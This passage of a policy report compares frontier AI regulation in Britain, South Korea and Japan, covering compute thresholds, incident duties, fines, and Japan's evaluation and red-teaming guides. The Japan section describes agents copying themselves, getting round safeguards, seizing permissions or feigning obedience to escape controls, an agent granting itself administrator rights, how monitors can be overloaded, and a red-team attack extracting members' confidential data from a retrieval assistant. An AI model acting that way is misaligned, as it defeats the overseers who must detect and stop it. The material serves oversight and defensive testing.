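| 3. Verification of safety claims | A regulator can require independent checks |
| 4. Training, testing and internal use | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
| 5. Safety evidence before release | Outsiders scrutinise safety assessments of high-risk systems |
| 6. Incident reporting | Developers must report incidents and near misses |
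| 7. Power to stop | The regulator can delay or ban deployment, or suspend a service |
| 8. Irreversible release | Stronger safeguards for models that nobody can recall |
| 9. Liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain, and remedies for individuals |
| 10. Whistleblowers | Protected channels for staff who raise concerns |

The government had already advised developers on many of these subjects in 2023. The committee's main change would be to take decisions away from developers. They had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company uses its own thresholds and judges whether its own systems meet them. Under the committee's proposal, ministers would set the limits because they answer to Parliament, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits.

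Suppose the institute's testers conclude that an unreleased model can guide a novice through a serious cyberattack, but the developer concludes from its own tests that it cannot. Under current law, the developer can release the model and the institute can only advise against it. Under the committee's plan, the regulator could order an independent check and delay the release in the meantime, and the developer would have to meet the government's threshold even if its own was looser. Keeping the institute separate from the regulator may make companies more open with its testers, who could not punish them. But the regulator would need enough expertise of its own to know when to act on the testers' findings.

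Here are the answers to the five questions for the proposed statute:

| Question | The committee's AI Safety and Security Bill |
|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Designation as a high-risk system, with reassessment after a material change in capabilities, safeguards or use |
| 2. What follows | Independent scrutiny before release, incident reporting, and restriction or suspension if the risks cannot be controlled |
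| 3. Who sets the line and who judges | Ministers set it on the institute's evidence, and a new regulator enforces it |
| 4. Safety argument | Yes in substance, because developers must substantiate their safety claims for independent evaluators |
| 5. Closeness to a source | Nearer to British licensing of hazardous plants than to any company's framework |

The first answer is the weak point, because ministers could designate systems by capability, compute or use, and each choice would produce a very different law. If they chose capability, they would have to write the thresholds that the government left to developers in 2023, when it thought the science of testing was too immature to make them precise. The committee points out that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction, so the proposed power to pause training would do little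 about training runs abroad. Control over what companies offer to British users would be easier to enforce.

### The government's answer

By convention the government replies to a select committee's report within two months, so a formal answer would be due in January 2027. Burnham gave an informal one on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other committees. He read out parts of a letter in which the AI Security Institute told him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though this remained highly uncertain. He proposed four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve good ends and stay out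 of the hands of bad actors.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, welcomed the principles as an echo of its report, according to his transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The principles cover incident reporting and independent verification, but they don't specify who sets the thresholds or give any regulator the power to stop a release. Byrne also asked whether the companies would accept them, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. Burnham answered that people in the companies, including Anthropic, had told him that intervention was needed.

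Burnham offered the principles as a basis for international agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says he wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. At home, it announces a new Cabinet committee on AI, £500 million for testing frontier models and strengthening cyber defences, and the passage of the cyber bill, but no bill on frontier AI. The business committee also wants an international convention, but it warned ministers not to let negotiations delay safeguards at home. The compact is due at a summit in November 2027 and would need the support of the United States, whose president has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

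## What does South Korea's AI Basic Act require of frontier models?

Since 22 January 2026, South Korea's AI Basic Act has required developers of very large AI models to manage the models' risks and report to the government. The UK, Japan, Singapore and Canada have no such statute. On the day the Act took effect, however, the South Korean government believed that these requirements did not apply to any model in the world.

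The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit. Most of it is industrial policy, such as support for research, data centres and start-ups. Lawmakers say 80–90% of the Act promotes AI rather than restricting it, according to Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The regulatory part has rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI, rules for "high-impact" systems (defined by their use in fields such as health care and hiring), and rules for the largest models, in Article 32.

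### Three conditions

Article 32 requires a covered business to find, assess and reduce risks while developing and operating its AI, as 김 (2026) explains in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*. The business must also set up a system to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The Assembly left it to a presidential decree to set how large a model must be to be covered.

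The government promulgated the decree on 21 January 2026, a day before the Act took effect, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. A system falls under Article 32 only if it meets all three of the decree's conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP in total
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology
- it could have a broad and serious effect on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights

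The condition about harm comes closest to a capability threshold, since it concerns the damage a system might do. But it specifies no particular danger, such as help with making a pathogen, and no test for one. It is also circular, because a developer is legally required to assess its model's risks only if the model could cause broad and serious harm, and it would normally need a risk assessment to find that out. A company that sincerely believes its model is harmless could therefore skip the assessment.

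Because of the state-of-the-art condition, coverage changes over time. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP might be at the frontier in one year and ordinary three years later. On a literal reading, Article 32 would then no longer cover it, although it could do as much harm as before.

The September 2025 draft of the decree covered a system if its training reached 10²⁶ FLOP and it met further criteria that the minister would announce, taking into account the state of the technology and the degree of risk (Chambers, *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, 2025). The final decree made those two considerations separate conditions, so developers know that computation alone will not bring a model under Article 32.

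### Counting to 10²⁶

The figure is a total number of operations, but several English accounts, including a translation of the ministry's press release, wrongly give it in operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about a hundred billion of the chips in the example below.

The ministry's non-binding safety guideline helps developers do the calculation. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the draft offered three methods: a theoretical estimate, a statistical estimate and a count based on hardware logs.

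A theoretical estimate can start from the model's design. For ordinary language models, engineers assume, as a rule of thumb, six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Training a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the threshold. A statistical estimate could extrapolate from measurements of smaller runs or part of the full run.

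Hardware logs show how many chips ran, for how long and how hard. The calculation is then

total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the training run achieves in practice. Take an invented company with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which trains a model for 90 days at 35% utilisation:

1. At full speed, the chips together perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.
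2. At 35% utilisation, they perform 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.
3. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is roughly a quarter of the South Korean threshold, though it would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. With 100,000 chips, the total would be 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model would meet the decree's condition on computation.

Small differences in the compute estimate can move a model across the Article 32 threshold. With 40,000 chips, the company would reach 1.09 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilisation but only 9.3 × 10²⁵ at 30%. A developer that wanted to stay outside Article 32 would have a reason to choose the method that gave the lower figure.

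### Which models meet the conditions?

When the Act took effect, the government thought no existing model met the criteria, in South Korea or abroad, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). That was a bold claim about foreign models, because their developers often do not publish how much computation they used. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training computation from public information, had already put Grok 3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025, above 10²⁶ FLOP. If that estimate is right, the government must have thought Grok 3 failed one of the other two conditions.

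Developers have trained larger models since the January assessment, so it may be out of date. In November 2026 김 restated the three conditions but named no model that met them. The Korean company Naver built its 2026 framework around the Act's high-impact category, which makes sense if its models are far below the threshold.

The Act applies to foreign companies whose AI affects people in South Korea. A foreign company with no office there must appoint a local representative if it meets any of several thresholds, such as total revenue above 1 trillion won (about $660 million) or a million daily users in the country. The law firm Cooley says this representative is legally responsible for answering the government's inquiries and handling safety reports. The Act does not apply to AI used solely for national defence or security.

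Responsibility under Article 32 normally stays with the company that trained the model, but a business that substantially modifies someone else's model may take on the duties itself. According to Eichen, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the ministry's examples include retraining at least a third of the parameters, fine-tuning that changes a model's risks, and building the model into a high-impact system. A Korean company that adapted a covered American model could therefore count as a frontier developer under the law.

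### Where the number came from

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required American developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, one day before South Korea promulgated its Act.

In the press release on the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), South Korean officials explained that they had set the compute threshold in light of advances in the technology and regulatory trends overseas, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". A note to the release compares the threshold with the EU's 10²⁵ and the 10²⁶ in California's SB 53.

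California's SB 53 cannot be the original source of the 10²⁶ figure, because the ministry's first draft, dated 8 September 2025, already contained it and California's governor did not sign the bill until 29 September. Officials may have read the bill while it was still before the legislature, but its figure came from the same earlier American source. The shared number alone would be weak evidence of borrowing, but the ministry's own explanation confirms it.

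South Korea took the computation threshold from the American order, which was mainly about reporting, but took little else from it. The threshold does not come from a developer's framework, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind used computation to decide when to test a model again, and neither policy treated a fixed total as a sign of danger. According to Baker Botts, the draft guidelines match the developer's duties to the EU AI Act, Korean technical standards and the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. Under such general standards, any organisation with a hazardous product is expected to identify, assess and mitigate risks.

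The ministry chose the higher of two well-known compute thresholds, which covers fewer models. This fits the release, which describes the decree as focused on promoting AI, with only the minimum of necessary regulation. In the EU, passing the threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate models below it. In South Korea, passing 10²⁶ FLOP is only one of three conditions that must all be met, so Article 32 doesn't cover a model trained with less computation, however clear its danger is.

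### What a covered developer must do

Eichen gives the fullest account of how the ministry expects developers to carry out Article 32. A developer has to run a risk management programme over the model's whole life, including these steps:

- **Identify.** The developer looks for systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and ways to misuse the model, drawing on research, past incidents and red teaming.
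- **Assess.** A group with varied expertise rates each risk by factors such as severity, likelihood and how manageable it is. This group must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams, and it updates the assessment every quarter.
- **Mitigate.** The developer ranks the risks, plans measures against them and seeks approval for the plans, at a more demanding level for greater risks. It then repeats the assessment to see whether the measures worked.

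The developer must also prepare for safety incidents, a term that covers harmful or illegal output, leaks of personal information, major malfunctions, loss of control over the system, and physical or social harm. It must define what counts as an incident, watch for early warning signs, appoint a dedicated response team and train everyone involved with the system in the response procedures.

Several deadlines apply:

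| Event | What the developer owes the ministry |
|---|---|
| It learns of a safety incident | A report within 24 hours, a first account of its response within 7 days and a report on the resolution within 15 days |
| It changes the model in a way that raises the risk, or discovers a new risk | Updated documents within one month |
| It determines that the model meets the three conditions | Documents on risk management and incident response within three months |

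In some respects these duties are stricter or broader than their counterparts elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Most company frameworks leave out bias and leaks of personal data.

Much of this detail has little legal force. Eichen describes the guidelines as non-binding interpretation that is likely to change. In September 2025 the ministry published a draft notice on how to fulfil Article 32. The notice would rank below the decree but above the guidelines. The ministry was still consulting on a draft in August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect.

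### Thresholds and the duty to stop

If a covered developer found that its new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, an if-then commitment would require it to hold the model back until its safeguards worked, or stop altogether.

Under the South Korean rules, the developer would record the risk, rate it as severe, have senior staff approve a mitigation plan, assess the risk again and send the ministry its documents. The rules do not specify how much remaining risk is too much. The three-month deadline runs from when the developer determines that the model is covered, regardless of when the model is released, so the model could be on the market before the ministry read anything about it.

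According to DLA Piper, the ministry can investigate a suspected breach of Article 32 and order the developer to suspend or correct the unlawful conduct. A developer that released the pathogen model with weak safeguards might be in breach, because it must mitigate risks as well as document them. It could argue that it had followed every required step and that no rule defined adequate mitigation. Cooley describes the power more broadly, as one to suspend a service that threatens safety. The choice between these readings would decide the case, since only Cooley's clearly covers a developer that has followed every required step and still has a dangerous product.

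The Korean rules omit several other common elements of company frameworks. They do not specifically require developers to protect model weights from theft or to test for dangerous abilities at set points in training. Risk assessors must be independent of the development team, but they can all be company employees. Article 32 requires developers to submit the results to the minister, but not to publish them. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, so outsiders can compare a company's promises with what it does.

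### Fines on hold

If a developer neglects Article 32, the ministry must first issue a corrective order, and can impose a fine only if the developer ignores it. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), and there are no criminal penalties for failing to comply. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Lee argues that the Korean maximum would mean little to most medium-sized and large companies. It is negligible for a company that can pay for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

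Even that penalty is on hold until at least January 2027, because the ministry promised a grace period of at least one year. The ministry has also generally put off investigations, except in rare cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. Eichen notes that the ministry can still issue corrective orders during the grace period. The ministry has also opened a help desk for companies that are unsure whether the Act covers them.

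Some businesses had wanted more relief, and at least one member of the Assembly proposed delaying the Act until January 2029. In December 2025, the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves and kept the draft decree without major changes (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Article 32 has therefore been binding since January 2026, but there is almost no prospect of enforcement in its first year.

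### Objections from industry and civil society

The most developed criticism of the compute threshold is in ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025). ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a think tank in Washington. It argues that computation measures the resources that went into a model and says little about its effects:

- Different kinds of AI need very different amounts. A line that catches large language models could miss a powerful vision model, and a lower one would include many harmless systems.
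- Developers can make a model much more capable with a little fine-tuning, which adds hardly any computation.
- Faster chips and better algorithms soon make any fixed figure obsolete.

ITIF wants the Assembly to remove the threshold. In its place, South Korea's AI Safety Institute would test models after deployment, particularly in high-impact sectors, and publish the results.

These arguments predate the final decree, which resolves some of them. Its condition on harm excludes large but harmless models. However, the decree does not address small but dangerous models, and the fine-tuning argument still applies in full. ITIF's alternative, testing after deployment, comes too late for models whose weights have already been stolen or published. Because developers know the computation in advance, a law could use it to decide which models to examine, and then use tests to decide what must happen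 to them. South Korea uses computation to select models but does not use tests to decide what must happen next.

In its filing of 24 August, BSA (2026), a software trade association, asked the ministry to postpone the notice on Article 32 until work on revising the Act was finished. The request makes administrative sense, since companies would otherwise prepare for rules that might soon change. But postponement would leave the only detailed instructions non-binding for longer.

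The complaint that the Act overburdens small companies has little to do with frontier models. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% did not feel ready to comply, according to Lee. Hardly any start-up could afford to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, so their worries must mostly concern the labelling and high-impact rules.

Civil society groups object that the law is too weak, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) reports their view that the regulation is "virtually non-existent". South Korea's human rights commission warned that the draft decree's lack of clarity would probably create gaps and loopholes. The critics have a strong case on Article 32, because a duty that applies to nobody and carries a suspended fine of $20,300 has little practical effect.

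### Bills to amend the Act

Members of the Assembly proposed changes to the Act within months of it taking effect in January 2026. 안 (2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*) counted nine amendment bills proposed between 22 June and 3 August. By 7 August, seven had gone to the Assembly's science and technology committee and the other two were open for public comment.

Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues proposed the most important bill for frontier models on 3 August. It would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the present law contains only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate system for managing high-risk models. They don't mention Article 32, which was supposed to be such a system but which the government thinks covers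 no one.

A power to designate models could fix a defect in the current rules. Under Article 32, officials cannot act on a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if their own tests show that it can hack into power stations. Designation could let them act on a model's capabilities, but that would depend on the criteria, which could as easily refer to computation or to the model's use in critical infrastructure. The Commons business committee in Britain recommended a similar designation of high-risk systems that November, but also left the criteria open.

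Kim Hyun of the ruling Democratic Party and 11 colleagues proposed rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The rules would require businesses to set the limits of an agent's authority in advance and to manage the security risks and malfunctions that can arise when it connects to outside systems. They would guard against loss of control, but would apply to ordinary commercial agents whatever their capabilities. Another bill, from Chae Hyun-il of the same party, would require public bodies to carry out security reviews before they use AI.

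One package of amendments is already law, but it did not change the frontier rules. The Assembly passed it in December 2025, before the Act took effect. The accompanying changes to the decree, due in July 2026, covered matters such as which groups count as disadvantaged in their access to AI and which AI products public buyers should consider first, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The three conditions were still in force in November.

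### The AI Safety Institute

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, a month before the Assembly passed the Act. The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a public research body. Article 12 gives it a legal basis and the tasks of analysing risks, developing standards and methods for safety evaluation, and cooperating with other countries. Like its British counterpart, it has no power to approve or block a model. Developers covered by Article 32 report to the minister, not to the institute.

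In *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델 실천강령 안내서*, 최, 송 and colleagues translated and explained the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI for Korean readers. The Code is the European version of the developers' template and includes capability-based tiers of risk. The guide is for information and research and carries a disclaimer that it does not represent any institution's official position, but it shows that people at the institute had studied capability tiers closely, whether or not their colleagues in the ministry wanted such tiers.

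*AI 안전의 개념과 범위* (유, 노 and 조), written by two members of the institute's staff and a researcher from the Software Policy & Research Institute, tries to define "AI safety". It found that Korean policy discussions mixed the term up with trustworthiness, ethics, robustness and responsible AI, and that it was unclear whether safety was purely technical or also included companies' ethical responsibilities. The Act reflects the broad view. Its frontier duties cover threats to fundamental rights as well as threats to life, whereas American developers' frameworks typically cover only catastrophes.

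### Was it the first law of its kind?

Officials described the frontier duty as a world first, although Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters the government was not boasting. Jie's report explained the claim by saying that the EU looks at how people use AI, while South Korea applies technical thresholds. But the EU considers both use and technical thresholds, and the ministry had cited the EU's compute threshold two months earlier.

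| | EU AI Act | South Korea's Article 32 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
| Frontier duties took effect | August 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| Compute line | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁶ FLOP, with two further conditions | 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties for large companies |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from cyberattack | Manage risks, monitor incidents, report to the minister | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers |

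South Korea was the second jurisdiction to pass a law imposing safety duties on frontier developers, after the EU, and the third to bring one into force, after the EU and California. Because the EU is a union of countries and California is a US state, South Korea can fairly claim only to be the first country to impose such duties through its own national statute. When that statute took effect, developers in the EU's 27 member countries had already been under similar and wider duties for more than five months.

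### The five-question test

These answers describe Article 32 and its decree as they stood in November 2026, together with the ministry's guidelines.

| Question | Article 32 of the AI Basic Act |
|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Training computation, but only for state-of-the-art systems that could cause broad and serious harm |
| 2. What follows | Risk management, incident monitoring and reports; no duty to stop, though the minister can order a developer to suspend unlawful conduct |
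| 3. Who sets the line and who judges | The government sets the compute line; the developer first judges whether its model is covered, and the ministry can investigate |
| 4. Safety argument | None, though the developer must document its risks and what it has done about them |
| 5. Closeness to a source | The compute figure follows an American government standard; the duties resemble general risk management standards, not a company's framework |

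Baker Botts's summary of the September 2025 drafts qualifies the answer to question 4, because it lists "safety cases" among the documents that a business would update after an incident. The phrase may be the law firm's own, and Eichen's account of the final guidelines describes nothing like a safety case. A developer could satisfy the guidelines with an accurate list of risks and countermeasures, without arguing that the model is safe enough to release.

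## What do Japan's evaluation and red-teaming guides ask for, and do they set thresholds?

Japan's AI Safety Institute published two guides in September 2024, four months after Japan signed the Seoul statement on dangerous capabilities and thresholds. One explains how to evaluate an AI system for safety, and the other how to attack it as an adversary would. Neither sets a capability threshold or advises developers to withhold a model because of what it can do. The guides are for any business that builds or offers a product based on a language model, whereas the UK's 2023 guidance addressed frontier developers.

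### Twelve perspectives

The Japan AI Safety Institute published its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* on 18 September 2024. In March 2025 it added test items for systems that handle images, and in version 1.20, dated 7 July 2026, it added items for AI agents.

The guide defines AI safety much more broadly than company frameworks do. Under its definition, a safe system also treats people fairly, protects their personal data, resists attack and is open enough for others to check. The guide turns these aims into "perspectives" for evaluating a system.

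| Perspective | What the evaluator hopes to find |
|---|---|
| Control of toxic output | The system holds back abusive language and information about terrorism or crime |
| Prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation | The system checks facts and does not steer users' decisions |
| Fairness and inclusion | Output is free of harmful bias and easy to read |
| Addressing high-risk and unintended use | Use outside the intended purpose causes no serious harm |
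| Privacy protection | Protection matches the sensitivity of the data |
| Ensuring security | Attackers cannot extract secrets, or alter or stop the system |
| Explainability | Users can see the grounds for an output, as far as is technically reasonable |
| Robustness | Output stays stable when input is garbled, mistaken or hostile |
| Data quality | Data is sound and its origins are on record |
| Verifiability | Logs and documents allow checks at every stage |
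| Autonomous behaviour (agents only) | The agent keeps to the user's goal |
| Interaction with the external environment (agents only) | The agent does no harm through tools, other agents or machines |

The last two are new in the 2026 version, where they form a single heading, "observation and control".

### Testing for refusals

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons appear under the control of toxic output. The evaluator enters prompts meant to draw out information that could help with such weapons, with cyberattacks or with terrorism, and checks that the system refuses or leaves the information out. Other items under the same heading are:

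- whether the system withholds discriminatory or otherwise distressing content
- whether its score on a measure of toxicity is acceptable
- whether it copes with a picture and a text that are harmless separately but harmful together
- for an agent, whether it can detect and block harmful information in its exchanges with the outside world

The Japan AI Safety Institute gives no pass mark for any of these. The business decides how many prompts to try, how many failures to tolerate and what toxicity score is acceptable.

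These items test what a system will output, whereas a capability threshold concerns what the model is able to do. Suppose one model has no knowledge of culturing pathogens, and another could guide a novice through the work but has been trained to refuse. If an evaluator asks each 500 dangerous questions and gets no useful answers, both pass. Anthropic's first scaling policy would have required stronger security for the second model, in case someone stole it.

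The Japanese approach is sensible for a company that uses someone else's model over the internet, because it holds no weights that could be stolen and its customers only use the finished product. For a company that trains its own powerful model, the same test would miss the danger that frontier frameworks are meant to catch.

In the guide, the institute also limits evaluation mainly to a system's direct effects on its users and on the networks, databases and services it connects to. It considers wider effects on society important but thinks the methods for evaluating them need more work. This scope mostly leaves out the people most at risk from a biological weapon, who are neither users of the chatbot nor part of its network. However, the perspective on toxic output mentions harm to the lives of "other stakeholders", so evaluators have some reason to consider them.

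The institute refers readers to the EU AI Act, whose criterion is based on use, as one example of how to decide which uses are high-risk.

### What the 2026 revision added for agents

Staff at the Japan AI Safety Institute collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 documents to revise the guide, according to the institute's summary. Several come from the debate on losing control of AI. In these, an agent might copy itself until nobody can manage the copies, get round its safeguards, take permissions it was not given, or feign obedience to win a person's trust and escape a safety control. The Japanese guide comes closest to the frontier agenda here, because the Seoul ministers had named evasion of human oversight as one of their two examples of dangerous capabilities.

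Its response is different, however. The institute assumes that some misbehaviour will slip past whatever precautions a business designs in, so it asks for three kinds of measure. For autonomous behaviour they include:

| Measure | Examples of what to check |
|---|---|
| Prevention | The agent has only the access it needs and cannot carry out unauthorised file operations |
| Observation | The business can detect tampering with the agent's memory, drift from the original goal, and tasks it has listed as high-risk, such as deleting files or raising the agent's own privileges |
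| Control | A person can step in and stop the agent when something abnormal happens during a high-risk task |

Suppose a company uses an agent to sort invoices, and the agent tries to give itself administrator rights. The company has listed this as a high-risk task, so the monitoring system raises an alarm and an employee stops the agent. This is an if-then rule, but it is triggered by what one agent does while running, and the response is to stop that agent. Company frameworks are triggered earlier, by what tests show a model can do.

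The rule depends on someone noticing the alarm, and the institute lists monitoring overload as a risk because an overactive agent can produce more alerts and approval requests than people can handle. It also suggests recording the agent's written reasoning, although it notes an argument that, for safety reasons, developers should not collect or store this text. As a compromise, it suggests encrypting the record and opening it only to investigate misbehaviour.

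The institute classifies agents by how independently they act (assisting, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous) and by what they can reach (limited information, digital systems or physical machines). An agent's place in this grid depends on the permissions its owner has granted, so a mediocre model that runs factory robots unsupervised would rank higher on both scales than a highly capable one that only drafts summaries for an employee. The grid is a good guide to the harm an accident could cause, but it gives little indication of what a thief or malicious user could do with the more capable model.

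The institute also recommends that evaluators check whether management has set an acceptable level of risk for its use of agents. This is the closest the guide comes to the thresholds companies promised at Seoul. But the company chooses the level, and the institute does not ask it to publish that level or specify what should happen if an agent exceeds it.

### Red teaming in fifteen steps

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) is more practical. The first version appeared on 25 September 2024. For the second, dated 31 March 2025, the institute's staff red-teamed a working system and wrote up each step. The guide divides the exercise into three processes.

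Steps 1–5 cover planning and preparation. Management approves the exercise and forms a red team. The lead attacker must be independent of the manager responsible for the system and may come from outside the company. The team finds out how the system works and who supplies the language model, decides whether to attack the live system or a copy, and agrees whom to alert if something goes wrong.

**Planning and conducting attacks (steps 6–10).** The team works out what could go wrong and how an attacker might cause it, ideally with experts in the relevant field, such as doctors or pharmacists for a medical system. It then attacks in three stages. First, it tries many known attacks on the model, often with automated tools, and has experts check the apparent successes, since many are false alarms. Second, it adapts the attacks that work to this particular system. Third, it runs them against the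 whole system to see whether a harmful output leads to actual harm.

**Reporting and improvement (steps 11–15).** The team reports its findings. The system's manager adds an estimate of the likelihood and business cost of each problem, draws up an improvement plan for management to approve, and later checks that the repairs worked, repeating the attacks if necessary.

The system the institute attacked uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that it searches a collection of documents and bases its answers on what it finds. One scenario in the guide concerns an organisation's internal assistant of this kind. The worry is that the assistant will reveal one member's confidential information to another. The red team tests for this in order:

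1. It checks whether the database holds more confidential information about members than it needs to.
2. It poses as a member and tries to get the model to disclose that member's information.
3. If the model does so, the team checks whether the information gets past the filters on the system's output and reaches the attacker.

A leak at the third step is a fault in the organisation's system, whatever the model's abilities. The company could fix it without changing the model, by deleting unnecessary records or restricting who can search them. A frontier developer red-teaming a model to see whether it will help with biological weapons needs the same patience and many of the same techniques, but the danger is in the model itself, and every product built on it may have the same problem.

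The institute notes that a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. Suppose a hypothetical attack works 2% of the time. One attempt would probably fail, 100 attempts would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of at least one success, and it would take 149 to pass 95%. The institute therefore advises teams to decide in advance what counts as a successful attack and how many times to try. It also warns that real attackers may succeed even if every attack in the exercise fails, since a red team has limited time and money. The institute does not ask businesses to answer that objection, as a safety case would have to.

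### Thresholds, release and readers

The only threshold in the evaluation guide is a cut-off for software that sorts harmless images from hostile ones. If a business sets the cut-off too high, hostile images get through, and if it is too low, the software rejects harmless ones.

The "stop/go criteria" in the red-teaming guide are for deciding when to halt the exercise because its attacks are disrupting the system, not for deciding whether to release a model. The institute recommends red teaming before a system's first release, partly so that problems are found early enough not to delay it. The guide tells teams to leave time for repairs, but it does not discuss what to do if a serious flaw cannot be fixed, and it does not require them to postpone the release in that case.

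Both guides address "AI developers" and "AI providers", two categories from the government's general guidelines for business. In practice, this means the managers who run development and the executives who are responsible for it. The red-teaming guide describes five ways an organisation might obtain its language model, four of which start from a model somebody else made. The guides also cover companies that train frontier models, but give them the same advice as a firm adding a chatbot to its website.

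In 2025 the institute released an open-source tool for evaluating AI systems, whose code anyone can use and alter. It too was meant for businesses that develop or operate AI systems, to help them carry out their own evaluations (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026, report on the tool). Eleven companies, including NTT, Fujitsu, NEC, Preferred Networks and Microsoft, took part in a task force on improving it (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026, English summary). Of the eleven, only Microsoft is among the twelve developers whose frontier frameworks METR compared.

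### A law without penalties

Neither guide is binding, and the law behind them, the AI Promotion Act promulgated on 4 June 2025, adds little force. According to slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute, the Act requires businesses to cooperate with government measures on AI and provides for the state to give them guidance, advice and information. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that sells AI products, reports that the Act took full effect on 1 September 2025 and carries no penalties. On 23 December the Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan, with a slogan about making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. TIMEWELL says the planned investment is more than ¥1 trillion and the plan would expand the institute towards 200 staff, about the size of its British counterpart.

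Most of the content comes from the *AI Guidelines for Business*. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry first published them in April 2024 and issued version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, according to Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026). The guidelines give businesses ten common principles, including safety, fairness, AI literacy and innovation, and distinguish between companies that develop, provide or use AI. The institute took the six main elements of its evaluation guide from these principles. The latest version of the guidelines also defines AI agents and "physical AI", a category TIMEWELL describes as new.

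The ministries define AI governance as keeping risks at a level stakeholders can accept while getting the most benefit from AI. That leaves each company to find out what its stakeholders will accept. Like the Promotion Act, the guidelines reflect a policy of encouraging companies to use AI. The institute repeats in its evaluation guide that it does not intend to restrict AI's development or spread.

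### The Hiroshima code

Japan's advice for the most advanced models is in an international code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. The Hiroshima AI Process produced the code under Japan's leadership in 2023, when Japan was president of the G7 group of wealthy democracies. The G7 published it on 30 October that year, three days after the UK published its paper on frontier AI safety.

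The code is voluntary and lists eleven actions. It asks developers to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including by red teaming, and to look for misuse after release. It also asks them to publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, adopt and disclose risk management policies, and protect model weights. The remaining actions cover labelling AI-generated content, research, technical standards and data handling.

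The G7 code, unlike the two guides, deals with dangerous capabilities. It asks developers to consider risks including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber abilities, and models that copy themselves. It also calls on them not to build or deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, but it does not define "substantial" or set a test for when a model is too dangerous to release. A developer could follow the code by adopting either a framework with capability thresholds or a general risk policy without them.

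The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025. Companies that choose to take part answer the same questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. Outsiders can therefore compare companies, which they cannot do with South Korea's confidential reports to a minister. However, a company can take part fully even if it reports that it has no thresholds.

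### The Cabinet's response to Claude Mythos

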